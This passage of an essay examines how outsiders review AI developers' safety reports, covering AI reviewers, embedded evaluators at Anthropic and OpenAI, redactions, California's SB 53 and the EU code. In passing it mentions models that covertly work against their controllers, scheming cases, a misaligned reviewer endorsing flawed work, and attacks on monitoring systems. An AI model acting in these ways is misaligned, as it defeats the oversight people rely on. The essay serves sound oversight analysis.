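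The review also disclosed that senior people had disagreed about whether to raise the risk level. This is useful to readers, who might otherwise assume the "low" rating was unanimous.

The criticisms deserve more weight than the praise because staff can check whether a mechanism failed without trusting Mythos 5. A misaligned model might also call the draft "largely faithful", and an honest model with a blind spot certainly could. Anthropic said the criticisms were fair and that, with more time, the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail, but it published the report anyway. Even a review that takes 24 minutes can come too late for developers to act on it.

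This was a single review, and nobody planted flaws to see how many Mythos 5 would find. But it shows that an AI reviewer can compare a document with the company's records, a check the older tests didn't include.

### When a model judges its relatives

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* praises the card as thorough and honest, but objects that the AI evaluators came largely from the same family as the model they were judging. Their agreement may therefore reflect shared assumptions. The essay argues that some of the verdicts are stated more confidently than the methods justify, but it doesn't argue that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

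*Section 4b*, a summary of part of the Mythos Preview card, reports that Anthropic tested whether Claude models rated transcripts higher when told that Claude had written them. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a measurable bias. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 favoured those transcripts by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, and Sonnet 4.6's bias fell between theirs and Haiku's.

This is reassuring about favouritism, but it doesn't rule out a shared blind spot. Two students who learned the same wrong formula will mark each other's wrong answers as correct, even if they don't know whose homework they are marking.

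AI judges might also favour long or authoritative documents, as people may. The four-model test doesn't settle this, because the researchers didn't vary the length of a case while keeping its content the same. Researchers could test this fairly easily by giving a model several versions of the same system card, including one padded with repetition and one rewritten in a more confident tone, and checking whether its verdict changed. The equivalent experiment with people might need 500 expert reviewers, but an AI can read each version in a fresh session, without remembering the others. The results would apply only to the models tested, so researchers would have to repeat the experiment as new models came out.

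### A document that nobody reads

If AI both writes and reviews a document, the person who has to approve it may check neither the document nor the review. *LLMs as Judges* mentions this kind of overreliance as a risk. The auditors who inherited a colleague's charts did less in response to a warning, which suggests that the risk is real.

Having a second AI review the document can make things worse if staff then skip their own reading. Suppose that an AI-written draft contains 10 serious flaws, and staff who read it carefully would find 5. The AI reviewer misses half of the flaws because it has the same blind spots as the AI that wrote the draft, and it finds 60% of the others, so it catches 3. If staff don't read the draft themselves, 7 flaws remain instead of 5, and everyone is more confident because the document has passed a review. If staff read it as carefully as before and find half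 of the remaining flaws, only 3 or 4 are left.

The AI review helps in this example only if people keep reading. Writing down their own doubts before they see the AI's would make it harder to skip the reading and would show them what the AI had missed.

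## Who should challenge developers' documents, and with what access?

No single kind of reviewer is well placed to challenge a developer's safety documents. Reviewers usually need the company's permission to see its internal evidence, and those without permission can see only what it publishes. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave some outside reviewers much more access than before, but both companies can still keep important evidence out of the published reports. There is also little public sign that companies act on what outsiders find.

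### What it takes to disagree

Access matters most when the mistake isn't visible in the document. METR had to keep asking before Anthropic learned that its training might have put real pressure on a model's reasoning. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders have usually arrived too late, when the developer was about to release the finished model. Some of the worst risks arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally. Many also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model it runs.

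Reviewers also need enough time. A reviewer with six weeks has to choose which claims to check, and may not get to one that is wrong.

The right to publish affects how much a favourable review is worth. In the earlier example, reviewers found 60% of serious flaws, so a document that survived their review deserved about 71% confidence from a reader who started at 50%. Now suppose the developer hires three such teams, working independently, and can quietly suppress any review it dislikes. A flawed document would still get at least one favourable review with probability

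$$1-0.6^3\approx 0.78$$

The published review then justifies only about 56% confidence, although its text hasn't changed.

OpenAI described its older terms for external assessors in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Assessors signed non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviewed and approved what they published. The contract extracts OpenAI released define the contract's own terms as confidential, so an assessor might not have been free to say what it had agreed to keep confidential.

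OpenAI offered to pay all its assessors, though some declined, and it never made payment depend on the results. That removes the most direct financial incentive to give a favorable assessment, but an assessor who hopes for another contract still has a reason not to displease OpenAI.

### Six evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving a team from METR "employee-like access". The six METR employees have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings but can't veto publication, as Boero (2026) explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. This is an improvement, because in the spring Anthropic could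 have blocked METR's reviews entirely. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

Redactions can still remove a great deal. On November 5, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, on how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose this, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

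According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were quite uncertain about it. A second expert would want to see evidence like this. Readers of the assessment can learn what METR concluded and roughly what is missing, but they can't check whether METR interpreted the missing evidence correctly.

Confidentiality doesn't always require withholding this much. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined misalignment risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, none of the companies had redacted anything important to its conclusions. Perhaps this is because competitors gain less from reading about a company's misbehaving agents than from learning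 how it speeds up its research.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which has a defined task. Apollo is looking for signs that models covertly work against the people who control them. METR is searching for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests.

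Goodfire studies what happens inside models, and its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

The assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The table compares the main arrangements with a review based on public documents.

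| Reviewer | Length | What the reviewer can see | Limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Ongoing | Internal tools, with employee-like access | Anthropic can require redactions but has no veto |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Four months | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records, plus approved staff | OpenAI can request redactions, and must confirm what employees say unless Apollo can prove it independently |
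| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Anyone with the public documents | Unlimited | Whatever the developer has published | None from the developer |

Under the rule about employees, if an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week, Apollo would need either independent proof, such as a gap in the logs, or a formal statement from OpenAI before publishing this. If OpenAI declined to give a statement, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited its conclusions. OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

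*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out Transluce's terms. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and has to approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and it will report which requests OpenAI grants or refuses.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most worrying term, because Apollo argued that some of the worst risks arise before a model is released. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone besides management will read them. The public will have to wait until OpenAI releases the model, which may never happen.

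OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September that evaluators would get employee-like access, and critics said the November agreements fell far short. One of them was Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. (Anthropic had let Claude Mythos 5 search its Slack channels.)

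OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for embedded assessments and that assessors can ask to speak to staff OpenAI hasn't already approved. It expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's and that it plans to do a fuller assessment in early 2027.

By December, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo might be unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect them doing so. If Apollo finds no evidence of misbehaviour, a careless reader could easily take that as good news. Apollo therefore considers its right to explain the limits of its work essential, and it says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that OpenAI agreed to that right.

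Reviewers who work only from public documents have none of these problems. Simula didn't need Anthropic's approval to criticise the Fable 5 card, and no company could edit the three counter-cases to Google DeepMind's scheming case. But these reviewers usually can't find out whether evidence missing from a document exists.

### Do companies act on what outsiders find?

Readers who learn that outsiders tested a model may assume that the developer fixed whatever they found. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, November 2026), Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for public evidence of such fixes. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

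The researchers classified 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks. For 154 (86%) of the 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk, they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

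A company counted as responding only if it documented a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. A company that quietly fixed a problem would therefore count as not responding, and so, presumably, would one that only corrected its risk report, as Anthropic did after hearing from METR. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154 problems that had no documented response, they would have dealt with 102 of the 179 (57%) instead of 25 (14%). Outsiders can't tell which figure is closer to the truth, so they shouldn't assume that companies fix the problems evaluators find.

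Developers could easily make their responses to outside reviewers clearer. Before OpenAI released its open model gpt-oss, it asked outside assessors to review how it had estimated the worst that someone could do by retraining the model. OpenAI then recorded which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others, so readers can judge its reasons instead of having to guess what happened to the advice.

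Casper and colleagues compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They concluded that formal rules on access, response, repair, verification and follow-up could make companies respond more consistently. Without such rules, companies decide for themselves whether to answer critics.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, requires some disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law as relying on companies to design their own ways of managing risk and to disclose the evidence behind them, while empowering government bodies to verify the companies' claims.

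Under the act as California passed it in 2025, a large frontier developer has to publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. When it releases a new frontier model, it also has to publish a summary of its risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services reports of critical safety incidents and summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. A developer can redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from its public documents, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

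The act doesn't require anyone outside the company to check the assessments, so a developer can comply by saying that no outside evaluator took part. It does ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that sincerely reads too much into weak evidence may therefore be within the law. Most of the problems reviewers found in Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's documents could have been honest mistakes of this kind.

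The Carnegie report calls SB 53 a critical first step but says California still needs to strengthen its evaluation ecosystem, ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, which may share any weaknesses in SB 53.

The EU requires developers to give more detail to a public authority. Developers can follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the code's safety chapter, a developer must give the European Commission's AI Office a model report by the time it puts one of the most capable models on the market, though it can sometimes send the full report a little later. The report must justify accepting the model's risks and describe conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must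 also document how the developer assessed and reduced the risks, and include any available reports from independent outside evaluators or explain why there are none.

Asking when the justification would fail is a good idea because it makes the developer write down some of its own defeaters. The AI Office gets the report without redactions, apart from any that national security laws require, while the public gets a summary at most. The office can therefore compare what a company tells regulators with what it tells everyone else. But the public can't easily judge how carefully the office reads the reports, so a company's statement that it has submitted one shouldn't reassure anyone much.

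### Close access or independence?

METR's closeness to Anthropic is both an advantage and a problem. It allows testing that nobody could do from a system card. According to METR, one of its employees spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and too little independence to be a meaningful check, and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have a conflict of interest.

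Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Unlike a bank, which can't remove its supervisors, Anthropic could end METR's access.

METR's record can support either side. It has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's evidence. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR said the company's July models had plausibly already crossed an early warning threshold. Yet in that review and the three earlier ones, it agreed that the risk itself was low or very low. That agreement could mean that Anthropic was right every time, or that METR found it hard to tell its hosts they were wrong.

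Complete independence may be impossible in such a small field. One of the Carnegie report's writers has since moved to Anthropic and another to California's Office of Emergency Services, while a third works at Transluce. One of its advisers is now at OpenAI. Excluding everyone with ties to the industry would also exclude many of the people who know what to look for. It seems better to include reviewers both with and without those ties, and to let outsiders repeat the insiders' tests wherever possible, so that trust in the results depends much less on who ran the tests first.

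### Open evidence or confidential evidence?

Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Cotra thinks companies' safety claims are still too vague to verify or disprove, so investigators should concentrate on producing better evidence, as scientists do. If they publish it, other companies can copy methods that work, and scientists outside the industry can join the debate.

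Publishing the evidence also lets readers judge the evaluators. If an evaluator announces only a verdict, readers can't tell a thorough investigation from a friendly one. Cotra accepts that redactions and limited staff make full openness impossible. When METR investigated an attack by OpenAI's systems on the site Hugging Face, it explained its methods but did not publish its prompts or code.

The case for confidentiality is also strong. Anthropic says some of its safety information could help malicious people, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of its training. Publishing a finding might do more harm than the flaw it reveals if it helps every competitor build a more dangerous model sooner. But a company can make this argument about almost anything embarrassing, and the public can't see the redacted text to check.

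An evaluator who has seen the full document can assess the redactions, as METR did in March when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report. METR considered the scope of the redactions and whether it agreed with the company's reasons for them. A developer could also let a second evaluator from another organisation, bound by the same confidentiality terms, examine the redacted evidence and publish its own conclusion. If both evaluators interpreted the evidence the same way, readers would have more reason to trust the result. A disagreement would show readers that the evidence was ambiguous without revealing any secrets.

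### Does harsh scrutiny lead to less disclosure?

Critics can examine only what a company discloses, so the most open company may attract the most criticism. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI invited assessors in voluntarily, yet the announcement brought headlines about how inadequate the programme was. Rodriguez and colleagues thought fear of criticism was one reason other companies don't publish cards for their child-safety classifiers.

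A result from economics helps explain when this fear prevails. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that sellers will reveal what they know about quality if buyers are suspicious enough of silence. Suppose four AI developers know that the chances of a serious flaw in their models are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Readers know the four figures but not which developer each belongs to, so they assume that a silent developer's chance is the average, 25%. The first developer gains by publishing its 10%. The average for the other three is then 30%, so the 20% developer gains by publishing too. That leaves an average of 35%, so the 30% developer also publishes, and readers can work out that the last one must be at 40%.

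Now suppose critics are so harsh that readers add 20 points to any risk a developer discloses. The best developer would appear to have a 30% risk if it published and a 25% risk if it kept quiet, so it keeps quiet, and so do the others. If readers also add 20 points for silence, the best developer would appear to have a 45% risk if it kept quiet and still only 30% if it published, so the incentive to disclose returns. In this example, harsh criticism discourages disclosure only if silent companies escape it.

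This supports the proposal to press silent companies at least as hard as open ones. When one developer reports a fault, critics could ask its competitors whether they have run the same test and what they found. For example, after OpenAI revealed that its classifier missed far more abuse images of Black children, the obvious next step was to ask the makers of similar tools for their figures. A refusal would be some evidence of a problem, but weaker evidence than in the earlier example, because real developers may stay silent to protect a secret or because they never ran the test.

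Going easier on companies because they are open could turn disclosure into a way of excusing faults. A model that is too dangerous to release remains so after its developer admits the danger. Mowshowitz responded more sensibly to OpenAI. He welcomed the agreements and the choice of assessors, but still wrote that they didn't meet Altman's commitment.

Nobody seems to have measured how criticism affects what AI companies publish, but at least one company, Anthropic, became more open after an unflattering review. METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May, and by October Anthropic had given METR's staff desks in its offices.
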